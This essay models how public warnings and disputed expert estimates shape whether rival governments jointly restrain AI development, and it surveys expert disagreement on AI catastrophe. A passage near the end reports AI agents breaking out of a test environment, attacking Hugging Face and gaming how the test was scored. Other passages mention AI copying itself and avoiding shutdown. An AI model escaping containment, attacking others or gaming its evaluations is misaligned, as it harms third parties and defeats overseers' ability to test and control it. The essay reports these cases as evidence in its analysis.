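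So reassurance can stop actors from exercising restraint even when they give it little weight. Suppose private evidence is ten times as precise as the public estimate (σ² = 0.005 and τ² = 0.05). The public estimate then makes up only one eleventh of the weight in each actor's own estimate. A public estimate of 1/3 still raises the cutoff for restraint from 0.50 to 0.61. If the true danger is 0.56, most actors will have a best estimate near 0.54, which is above the old cutoff but below the new one.

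However, understating the danger can do more harm than overstating it by the same amount. The reassurance in the table understates a danger of 0.6 by 0.27, and it leaves nearly everyone racing when joint restraint would have made each of them 0.6 better off. A warning that overstated a danger of 0.4 by 0.27 would lead 99 per cent of actors to restrain themselves, and they would benefit, because joint restraint is better than a race whenever θ is above 0. A warning would have to be further from the truth to do harm. If θ is really −0.1 and the public estimate is 2/3, about 84 per cent restrain themselves and each loses 0.26. The panel would make an error that large only if it were off by more than two standard deviations.

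This doesn't support exaggerating, because the model assumes that y is an honest reading and that everyone knows how accurate it is. Actors who expected exaggeration would discount the figure, and they might well expect it from a company or government that stands to gain from a slowdown.

### A precise warning permits restraint without securing it

In the model, making public evidence more precise eventually makes it harder to predict whether rivals will act on it.

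The number of equilibria depends on how fast each side of the cutoff equation rises with κ. The left-hand side is κ itself, so it rises by one for each unit of κ, while the right-hand side rises by at most √γ/√(2π). If γ is no more than 2π, or about 6.28, the right-hand side never rises faster than the left, so there is only one equilibrium. If γ is larger, there can be three. The outer two are stable, but the middle one is unstable because a small change in expectations would push actors away from it.

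In the running example γ was 5, just inside the limit. If the panel halves the variance of its error, so that τ² is 1/15 while σ² remains 2/15, γ rises to 22.5, and any public estimate between about 0.37 and 0.63 allows two stable outcomes. At y = 0.6, one stable cutoff is about 0.002 and the other about 0.95. Two governments that read the same careful report, each knowing the other had read it, could both hold back or both race, depending on what each expected the other to do.

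As the error in the public estimate shrinks towards zero, this range widens to include every y between 0 and 1, and the game becomes the original one in which everyone knows θ. A very precise public estimate determines the outcome only if it falls outside that range.

This still helps rivals whose private doubts would otherwise make a race certain. At θ = 0.4, for example, a precise public estimate makes joint restraint possible again.

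The same thing happens when an action succeeds only if enough actors join. *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, a set of lecture notes by Angeletos (2004), shows that the regime change game with a public signal has a unique outcome if the standard deviation of the private error, divided by the variance of the public error, is at most √(2π), or about 2.5. If the public error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the private error can be as large as 0.10, but if the public error falls to 0.1, the private error must be no more than 0.025. Each time public evidence becomes twice as accurate, private evidence must become four times as accurate to keep a single outcome. Angeletos mentions currency attacks, bank runs and riots as applications, and the arithmetic would be the same for a moratorium that needs a minimum number of companies to join.

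When two outcomes are stable, something other than evidence about the danger has to determine which one occurs. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, refer to an older economic literature on "sunspots", public events that have no bearing on the facts but coordinate behaviour because everyone expects them to. A treaty deadline or a joint appearance by heads of government might coordinate rivals on AI in this way. Such an event is needed even more in RAND's model, where a general race remains an equilibrium however grave or precise the warning.

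### Can public information do harm?

*Social Value of Public Information* is better known for its claim that public information can leave people worse off. Morris and Shin use a different model, based on Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose. Many actors each choose a number, which they want to be close to the true state θ and, with weight r, close to the numbers that others choose. Those who match the others best gain only what the rest lose, so society as a whole benefits only when the numbers are close to θ.

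Wanting to match the others makes each actor rely more on the public signal. If public and private signals are equally accurate, an actor gives them equal weight when estimating θ. The public signal gets three-quarters of the weight when the actor estimates the others' average estimate, and seven-eighths when it estimates what they think the others estimate. If the public signal has precision α (one divided by its variance) and the private signals have precision β, each actor gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)) in its choice, compared with α/(α + β) if it cared only about accuracy.

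The table shows what this does when r is ¾ and β is 1. The last column is the average squared distance between the actors' choices and the truth.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight it receives | Weight its accuracy justifies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

Everyone gives a public signal too much weight, so when it is wrong, they all make the same error. An unreliable signal is therefore worse than silence, but a reliable one still helps.

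Commentators took the result as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness. Slightly better public information does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. For any r, a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is better than none. Svensson considered it very unlikely that a central bank, with its staff and data, would have information eight times less precise than a single trader's. That argument is weaker for AI, where a company may know far more about its own systems than any public panel does.

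*Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong's reply published alongside Svensson's comment, accepts his conclusions and shifts the argument to errors that public and private evidence share. In its example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains some of the same error as everyone's private signals, or leave out the contaminated evidence and publish a figure half as precise. If the contaminated evidence contains twice as much of the shared error as the private signals do, the average squared error is 0.389 with the best estimate and 0.347 with the less precise figure. Svensson answered in a footnote that if the bank simply averaged the private signals, its evidence would contain no more of the shared error than they do. Publishing the best estimate would then reduce the average squared error to 0.20. For AI, the worrying case is a public report that relies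 on the same flawed tests that every laboratory already uses.

*Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) finds that Morris and Shin's original conclusion becomes considerably stronger when the central bank can also act on the economy directly.

### Whether coordination is worth having

These exchanges concern a model in which society gains nothing when actors match one another. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that the value of public information depends on this assumption. It compares, across a broad class of models, the degree of alignment actors want with the degree that would be best for all of them. Actors care about alignment too much in the beauty contest, but too little in a model of investment where each firm's spending makes the others more productive. In the investment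 model, more precise public information always helps, even though it makes total investment more volatile.

Joint restraint is much more like the investment case than the beauty contest, because each rival's restraint is supposed to make the others safer, so the original argument for keeping quiet has little force here. The earlier *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005) even finds that sharing evidence can help when the evidence becomes no more accurate. Welfare rises as more of the remaining error becomes common to all, provided that actors already respond to their information in the way that is best for the group and that each one's action encourages the others. Both papers assume that actions can be adjusted smoothly and that there is only one equilibrium, so neither covers a yes-or-no decision to stop with two stable outcomes.

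Angeletos and Pavan (2007) identify another way information can do harm, which may apply to AI. If actors would reach a bad outcome even when they knew all the facts, learning more brings them closer to it. In RAND's model, two countries that both know c to be 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race. If they both believed c to be 5, they might hold back. An accurate public finding that the danger was real but moderate could therefore end restraint that was benefiting both.

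Public estimates may also weaken the evidence they depend on. Morris and Shin point out that if actors give less weight to private information, they have less reason to gather it. A government that expects everyone to follow the international panel might cut back its own testing. The 2006 reply by Morris and colleagues adds that a central bank which successfully shapes market opinion, and then looks to the market for guidance, mainly finds its own views repeated there. A panel that surveyed experts after publishing its estimate could likewise mistake their agreement for confirmation.

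### Telling only some of the rivals

A warning can be given to only some people. Cornand and Heinemann argue in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (2008) that an authority worried about overreaction should make its information as precise as possible and sometimes limit how many people receive it.

They use the beauty contest but let the announcement reach only a share P of the actors. Those who receive it know that many others have not, so they can infer less from it about what others will do. In equilibrium they give it a weight of α/(α + β(1 − rP)). With r at ¾ and public evidence one-eighth as precise as private, that weight is 33 per cent if everyone hears the announcement but only 17 per cent if half do. The average squared error is 1.33 when everyone is told, 1.00 when no one is, and 0.96 when half are. Half is the best share for these values.

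The best share of people to inform grows with the quality of the information. In *Can central banks talk too much*, a summary for general readers, Cornand and Heinemann advise releasing a signal to everyone if it is at least twice as precise as private information, and never withholding a signal entirely. To keep less reliable news from becoming common knowledge, they suggest releasing it in speeches, through selected newspapers or at irregular times.

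Their reasoning is an argument against partial release when the goal is joint restraint. Partial release works by weakening each recipient's confidence that others will respond, and rivals who are convinced of the threat lack that confidence. In the linear example, the same warning secured restraint almost every time when it was public, but 77 per cent of the time when it was given in secret briefings. A body that wanted rivals to act together would need to inform all of them and let each see that the others had been informed. Partial release makes more sense for an uncertain reassurance, which could stop nearly everyone from acting if it were fully public.

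Cornand and Heinemann also consider whether recipients would pass the news on, which would defeat the purpose of limiting its audience. In their simulations, no trader has an incentive to publish it in full, because an informational advantage is worth more to the trader than better coordination. A government that already wanted joint restraint would have the opposite incentive, since a warning is more useful to it once its rivals have heard it too. A company that discovered a danger common to all advanced AI systems might behave more like the traders, especially if it would lose a lead by disclosing the danger.

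## What happens when rivals read the same evidence differently?

In the models so far, governments that read the same public estimate agree about how accurate it is, though real governments may not. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their views closer, but sharing evidence will not remove a difference in priors.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

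In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

His illustration uses a coin that may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. Once they tell each other these figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own tosses. They then have to keep revising and announcing their figures, which the theorem implies will eventually match.

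Two rivals can know each other's estimate of a danger and still disagree. An example from Aumann, adapted here to two governments, has four equally likely situations, and the danger is real in situations 1 and 4. Government A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two, and government B can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, A puts the danger at one half, B puts it at one third, and each can work out the other's figure. But B can't rule out situation 3, in which A would not know B's figure. If B announces "one third", both can rule out situation 4. If A then says that its figure is still one half, B can rule out situation 3, where A's figure would have dropped to zero, and B moves to one half as well. The announcements bring agreement even though each government already knew the other's original figure.

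Two sides can agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose two laboratories each run a test that is equally likely to come out positive or negative, and the danger is real only if the results match. Each laboratory knows only its own result, so it puts the chance that the danger is real at 50 per cent. Repeating these estimates to each other would tell them nothing new, but comparing results would settle the question.

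Continued disagreement also does not prove that priors differ. Aumann's argument requires the two sides to believe each other's announcements, and rival governments have reasons to misstate what they think. Aumann adds that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. If neither explanation holds, the remaining difference lies in the priors, and he accepts that exchanging information cannot reconcile such "innate" differences.

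New evidence can still bring such governments to the same decision. In RAND's example with a possible loss of 10, a country has reason to join in restraint only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20 per cent. One government starts at 50 per cent and its rival at 5 per cent. A report that is four times more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it is not moves them to 80 and 17 per cent, so the sceptic still accelerates. A second, independent report of the same strength moves them to 94 and 46 per cent, which puts both above 20 per cent. This works because they agree on how strong each report is.

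### Expecting the rival to be less alarmed

Different priors can prevent joint restraint even when both governments take the danger seriously. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2008) studies the linear example without a common prior, defining q as the probability each player assigns to the other having a more optimistic outlook. The paper is about investment, but for AI, q can be the probability a government assigns to its rival having seen stronger evidence of danger than it has itself.

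Suppose both governments restrain themselves above the same cutoff κ, and one receives a signal exactly at κ. Its rival restrains itself only if the rival's signal is higher, which this government thinks has probability q. Therefore:

value of restraint at the cutoff = κ − 1 + q

indifference requires κ − 1 + q = 0

κ = 1 − q

This agrees with Izmalkov and Yildiz's result that a player acts if its signal plus q exceeds 1. The same rule applied in the earlier case, where a 70 per cent chance of a less alarmed rival put the cutoff at 0.7. If the two governments are alike and share a prior, q and the cutoff are both ½. If q is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8. Suppose that, at that cutoff, the danger is 0.7 and both governments can measure it almost perfectly. Each would gain 0.7 from joint restraint, but both carry on because each expects the other to be a little less alarmed.

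Neither government has to think that its rival's evidence is biased. Suppose each trusts its own reading but thinks its rival's tests read 0.01 too low four times out of five and 0.04 too high otherwise. The rival's reading is then correct on average and never far off, but q is 0.2. Izmalkov and Yildiz show that q can take any value between 0 and 1 however small the errors are. An intelligence report on the rival's average assessment of the danger would therefore not show how likely the rival is to be the more worried of the two, which is what matters here.

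The two governments cannot both be right, because each thinks there is a four in five chance that the other is less alarmed, and under a shared prior those two chances would have to add up to one. But one suspicious government is enough to do damage. If one government has a q of 0.2 and the other thinks either side is equally likely to be the more alarmed, Izmalkov and Yildiz's general formula gives both a cutoff of about 0.66 when errors are small and normally distributed. The unsuspicious government becomes more reluctant because it knows that its rival is more reluctant.

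In RAND's example, the gain from speed is 2, so by the same reasoning, small private doubts rule out restraint for values of c up to 2/q. This limit is 4 when q is 0.5 and 10 when q is 0.2. A higher q lowers the limit but, as before, cannot guarantee restraint.

Better private evidence can make the problem worse. Izmalkov and Yildiz also study actions that succeed only if enough people join. In the earlier example, with a joining cost of 0.3 and a gain of 1, actors joined if the action needed less than 70 per cent of them. Suppose the errors in their signals are small and normally distributed, and each actor now thinks that everyone else's signals run low by one standard deviation of the error. They then join only if the action needs less than about 32 per cent. If the errors are halved while the supposed bias stays the same size, the figure falls to about 7 per cent, because the same bias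 is now more likely to put the others' signals below the cutoff.

Izmalkov and Yildiz assume that the players know each other's beliefs about the errors. Hanson (2006) notes that standard models generally make this kind of assumption, since no agent in them can be unsure of another's prior. Governments surely are unsure of each other's priors, so q is a simplification.

### Three ways for experts to disagree

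Governments learn about the danger largely from experts, and experts disagree. The effect on the cutoff depends on why they disagree. The calculations below add expert panels to Morris and Shin's model of public information, which does not include them. As before, τ² is the error variance of the public estimate y, and σ² is the error variance of each private signal, here 2/15.

Suppose fifteen experts publish estimates, each with an independent error of variance 2. A typical error is then about 1.4, while the interesting values lie between 0 and 1, so the experts will seem to disagree wildly. But their average has an error variance of only 2/15. If everyone uses the average, the cutoff is again 0.10 when the average is 2/3 and 0.90 when it is 1/3. With five experts, the cutoffs would be 0.44 and 0.56, respectively. More independent experts therefore move the cutoff further from ½, down if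 their average is alarming and up if it is reassuring.

Experts who rely on the same tests will share some of their errors. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.2, even an unlimited number of them provide no more information than five independent experts.

A wide split among experts may instead mean that the field doesn't understand the problem, and that the average deserves less trust. The public estimate then becomes noisier and the cutoff moves back towards ½. Suppose the variance of the fifteen-expert estimate doubles to 4/15, and the true danger is 0.6. If the average is 2/3, the cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.38 and the chance that a government restrains itself falls from 99.8 to 84 per cent. If the average is 1/3, the cutoff falls from 0.90 to 0.62 and the chance of restraint rises from 1 to 33 per cent.

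So a noisier public signal helps joint restraint when the signal is reassuring and hurts it when the signal is alarming. In the linear example, the effect reverses at y = ½. Anyone who wanted to prevent restraint would gain by casting doubt on a panel's alarming findings, but not on reassuring ones.

Currency markets offer some evidence for this pattern. Prati and Sbracia (2010), in *Uncertainty and Currency Crises*, use the spread of economic forecasts to measure uncertainty about a country's economy. They find that uncertainty increases pressure on the currency when the economy is expected to do well and reduces it when the economy is expected to do badly. The joint action here is an attack on the currency, which a healthy economy discourages, so uncertainty encourages the attack when the average forecast is unfavorable to it. However, Prati and Sbracia prove that a broad class of currency-crisis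 theories, including the earliest ones, makes the same prediction, so their finding is consistent with the global-game explanation but doesn't favor it over those theories.

**Rival camps.** Each country may believe its own experts and dismiss the other's. If government A relies on an estimate y_A and government B on an estimate y_B, and each knows this about the other, Morris and Shin's reasoning gives two linked equations. The one for A is

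κ_A = Φ((κ_B − κ_A + (σ²/τ²)(κ_B − y_B)) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of A's forecast of B's private signal. The equation for B swaps the letters. A's own experts shape its estimate of the danger, but the estimate that appears directly in its cutoff is y_B, because B's experts affect what B will do. The table keeps the true danger at 0.6 and sets σ² and τ² at 2/15.

| A's experts | B's experts | A's cutoff | B's cutoff | Chance A restrains | Chance B restrains |
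|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 69% | 52% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 1% |

In the first three rows, A's experts are equally alarmed, but government A goes from almost certainly restraining itself to almost certainly racing as B's experts become more reassuring. A's experts also affect B's choice. When B's experts put the danger at 1/3, B restrains itself 52 per cent of the time if A's experts are alarmed and 1 per cent of the time if they are not. An alarmed scientific community in one country can therefore make the other country more willing to restrain itself without persuading anyone there, provided that the other government knows about the alarm and expects it to influence the first country's policy.

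If both governments had the same prior about which experts to trust, and both sets of estimates were public, they would combine the estimates and the camps would disappear. So if the camps persist after full disclosure, the governments must have different priors about which experts to trust.

### Why more data may not end the disagreement

According to standard results, two people who see the same long run of evidence end up agreeing, whatever their priors, as long as neither has ruled out the truth. These results assume that both know what the evidence would look like if the danger were real and if it were not. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even slight doubt about this can keep their beliefs far apart forever.

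In a version of their simplest example, two governments watch a long series of tests on AI systems. Government A expects about 70 per cent of the results to be alarming if the danger is real and 30 per cent if it is not. Government B expects 75 and 25 per cent. Each allows two percentage points either way. Each also sees a 1 per cent chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any percentage of alarming results is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. A begins with a two-thirds probability that the danger is real and B with one third.

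If 70 per cent of the results are alarming, A becomes almost certain of the danger. B expected something close to 75 or 25 per cent, so it concludes that the tests don't measure the danger and returns to its original estimate of one third. This doubles the gap between them. If the figure is 75 per cent instead, B becomes almost certain and A returns to two thirds. Whatever the percentage, the gap remains about one third or more. Before the tests begin, each government is about 99 per cent sure that it will learn the truth and that the other will not.

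Acemoglu and colleagues give a case where a reaction like B's is sensible. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should begin to suspect their instruments. Sceptics could likewise begin to doubt a safety test that flagged every AI system as dangerous.

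Whether the disagreement lasts depends on how people treat big surprises. In one family of models that Acemoglu and colleagues study, slight doubts about the tests cause lasting disagreement if the probability of a large surprise about them falls slowly with its size, as in a Pareto distribution. The disagreement fades if that probability falls very fast, as in a normal distribution. They also find that when doubts about the tests are small enough, beliefs stay close for a long period before they may separate again. Both sides interpret the coarse information in the first results in much the same way, but they differ again when they start to draw finer conclusions. Rivals might therefore agree for long enough to sign something and later disagree about what the tests meant.

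In the example, the governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand what percentage to expect under each outcome. If both had expected 70 per cent, both would have learned the truth. Such an agreement would help in practice but isn't guaranteed to work, because Acemoglu and colleagues construct other cases in which people agree on the likely percentages and still end up disagreeing.

### Can different priors explain any outcome?

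Economists have often defended the common prior by arguing that a theory without it can explain anything. *Investor Sentiments* seems to confirm this. Wherever the original game has two equilibria, Izmalkov and Yildiz can make either action the only rational one by varying q. An analyst could then attribute every race to a low q and every pause to a high one.

Researchers also disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann reports the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hanson notes that others are unconvinced. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are.

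Assuming a common prior rules out less than it seems to. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers models with finitely many possible situations, in which people have different priors but agree on which situations are possible. He shows that for any such model, and any finite number of levels of "what I think you think", some model with a common prior produces the same beliefs at all of those levels. The elimination argument needs only finitely many levels to settle what a government does, unless its signal is exactly at the cutoff. A sufficiently elaborate common-prior model should therefore predict the same choice in a finite version of the game. The freedom that critics object to comes largely from allowing any pattern of beliefs about beliefs, which a common prior does little to restrict.

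*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the claim that anything can happen without a common prior. Izmalkov and Yildiz's model restricts what can happen, since q matters only when the danger is between 0 and 1, and a higher q always lowers the cutoff.

An explanation based on q is still circular if the analyst infers q from the race that q is meant to explain. The analyst can avoid this by measuring beliefs separately, as Szkup and Trevino did when they asked participants in a coordination experiment what they expected others to do. With AI rivals, that would mean asking officials how likely they think it is that the other side is more worried than they are.

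## How far do experts and governments in fact disagree?

Surveys can measure beliefs about the danger without inferring them from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Surveys of AI experts show wide disagreement, although some of it arises because the surveys cover different catastrophes. Much less is known about what governments believe, and even less about what each government thinks its rivals believe.

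### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

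The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1 and 25 per cent. On these figures, between a quarter and a half of the researchers gave answers above the 20 per cent needed for restraint in the RAND example with a possible loss of 10.

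The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. In 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, an outcome described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050.

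The 10 per cent and 2 per cent estimates answer different questions, so they don't show a fivefold disagreement. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would count under AI Impacts' question but not FRI's, and a war that killed a billion people might count only under FRI's. FRI's question also stops at 2050, while AI Impacts' has no deadline.

Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from 37 countries, counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. By that standard, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

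None of these figures is for misaligned AI alone. AI Impacts' main question also covers disasters in which people use AI against one another. When AI Impacts asked about specific scenarios, 46 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83 per cent for AI that helps spread false information.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

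Worried researchers may be overrepresented, because nine in ten of those invited did not answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the existential threat for granted. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked every respondent about similar outcomes in two ways, using four wordings overall, and that the answers hardly changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

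That answers the objection about wording better than the objection about who replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of the second problem. It put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the researchers in 2023. AI Impacts' sample is far less selective, but it probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to draw up its list.

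Some people who have worked at those companies have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three: more than 10 per cent within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, about 50 per cent with no stated deadline from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. All three chose to speak publicly, so their estimates are weak evidence of their colleagues' views.

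Williams's figure also assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, whereas an ordinary forecast already includes whatever action the forecaster expects governments to take. Someone who expects governments to stop dangerous projects in time can therefore give a low figure and still think a race would be disastrous. In RAND's model, c depends on how much a race adds to the risk. Estimating that would require asking survey respondents for the chance of catastrophe twice, once assuming a race and once assuming restraint.

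A more basic objection is that nobody can check these probabilities. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they rest on no validated model or method, unlike most forecasts policymakers use. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and other experts, some likewise said that too little is known to estimate the risk, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors in the same poll put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called the evidence very weak.

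If the objection is right, it is a problem for the models of public warnings, because they assume everyone knows how accurate the public estimate is. The surveys are still good evidence that experts disagree, even if they are a poor guide to the size of the danger.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

If sceptical experts haven't met the arguments for concern, better communication should narrow the disagreement. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses, about 10 per cent.

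Field asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than how probable they thought catastrophe was, and the answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

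The clusters overlapped. Of all respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Only 21 per cent of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

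His own data only modestly support that explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to study safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship.

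Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a brief extract is a weak test of whether arguments can change people's minds.

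### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a much stronger test in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

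The participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that leaves the world economy or the human population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
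| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

After two months, the groups' estimates on the central question had moved little and were still more than a hundredfold apart. Some of that movement was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

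The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many logical steps, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Expectations about AI's abilities do not seem to explain it either, since both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive this century.

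The disagreement seems to come from different priors, which discussion alone would not reconcile. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open other explanations, including motivated reasoning. Their study also cannot show how common such a deadlock is among experts generally, because its 22 participants were chosen for disagreeing.

The last row of the table suggests that part of the disagreement was about timing. The medians were only ten points apart when the question covered a thousand years and counted a halving of the population or very low human well-being, as well as extinction, as severe harm. This is of limited help to negotiators, who have to decide what to do in the next few years.

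### The evidence that would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group.

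Rosenberg and colleagues expected that resolving even this crux would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As an example of a fairly informative crux, they describe a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent and would raise it to 3.4 per cent if a given event happened, or lower it to 0.4 per cent if it did not. By Bayes' rule, such an event is about 3.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A sceptic starting from the group's median of 0.12 per cent would need five independent findings of that strength to pass 20 per cent.

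The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Evidence that settled one group's question could therefore leave the other unpersuaded.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it. The attack demonstrated harmful AI behaviour of the general kind that the sceptics wanted to see. But it differs from an AI copying itself, acquiring resources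 and resisting shutdown, so a sceptic could reasonably hold that the main disagreement remains unresolved.

Track records have not settled whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from an earlier contest that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 both groups raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, though a large effect is not necessarily harmful.

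### Must they agree on the probability?

Rivals can disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and still both have reason to join in restraint, if they think the loss would be large enough. In the RAND example, coming first instead of second is worth 8, and the expected damage c must exceed 2 for a rival to have reason to join. If joint restraint would remove the whole risk, the loss has to exceed 10 at the concerned group's 20 per cent, which is slightly more than the prize for winning, and about 1,700 at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, or roughly 200 times the prize. A government that regarded human extinction as more than roughly 200 times as bad as coming second would therefore have reason to join even on the sceptics' figures.

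One sceptic said that a 1 per cent risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying.

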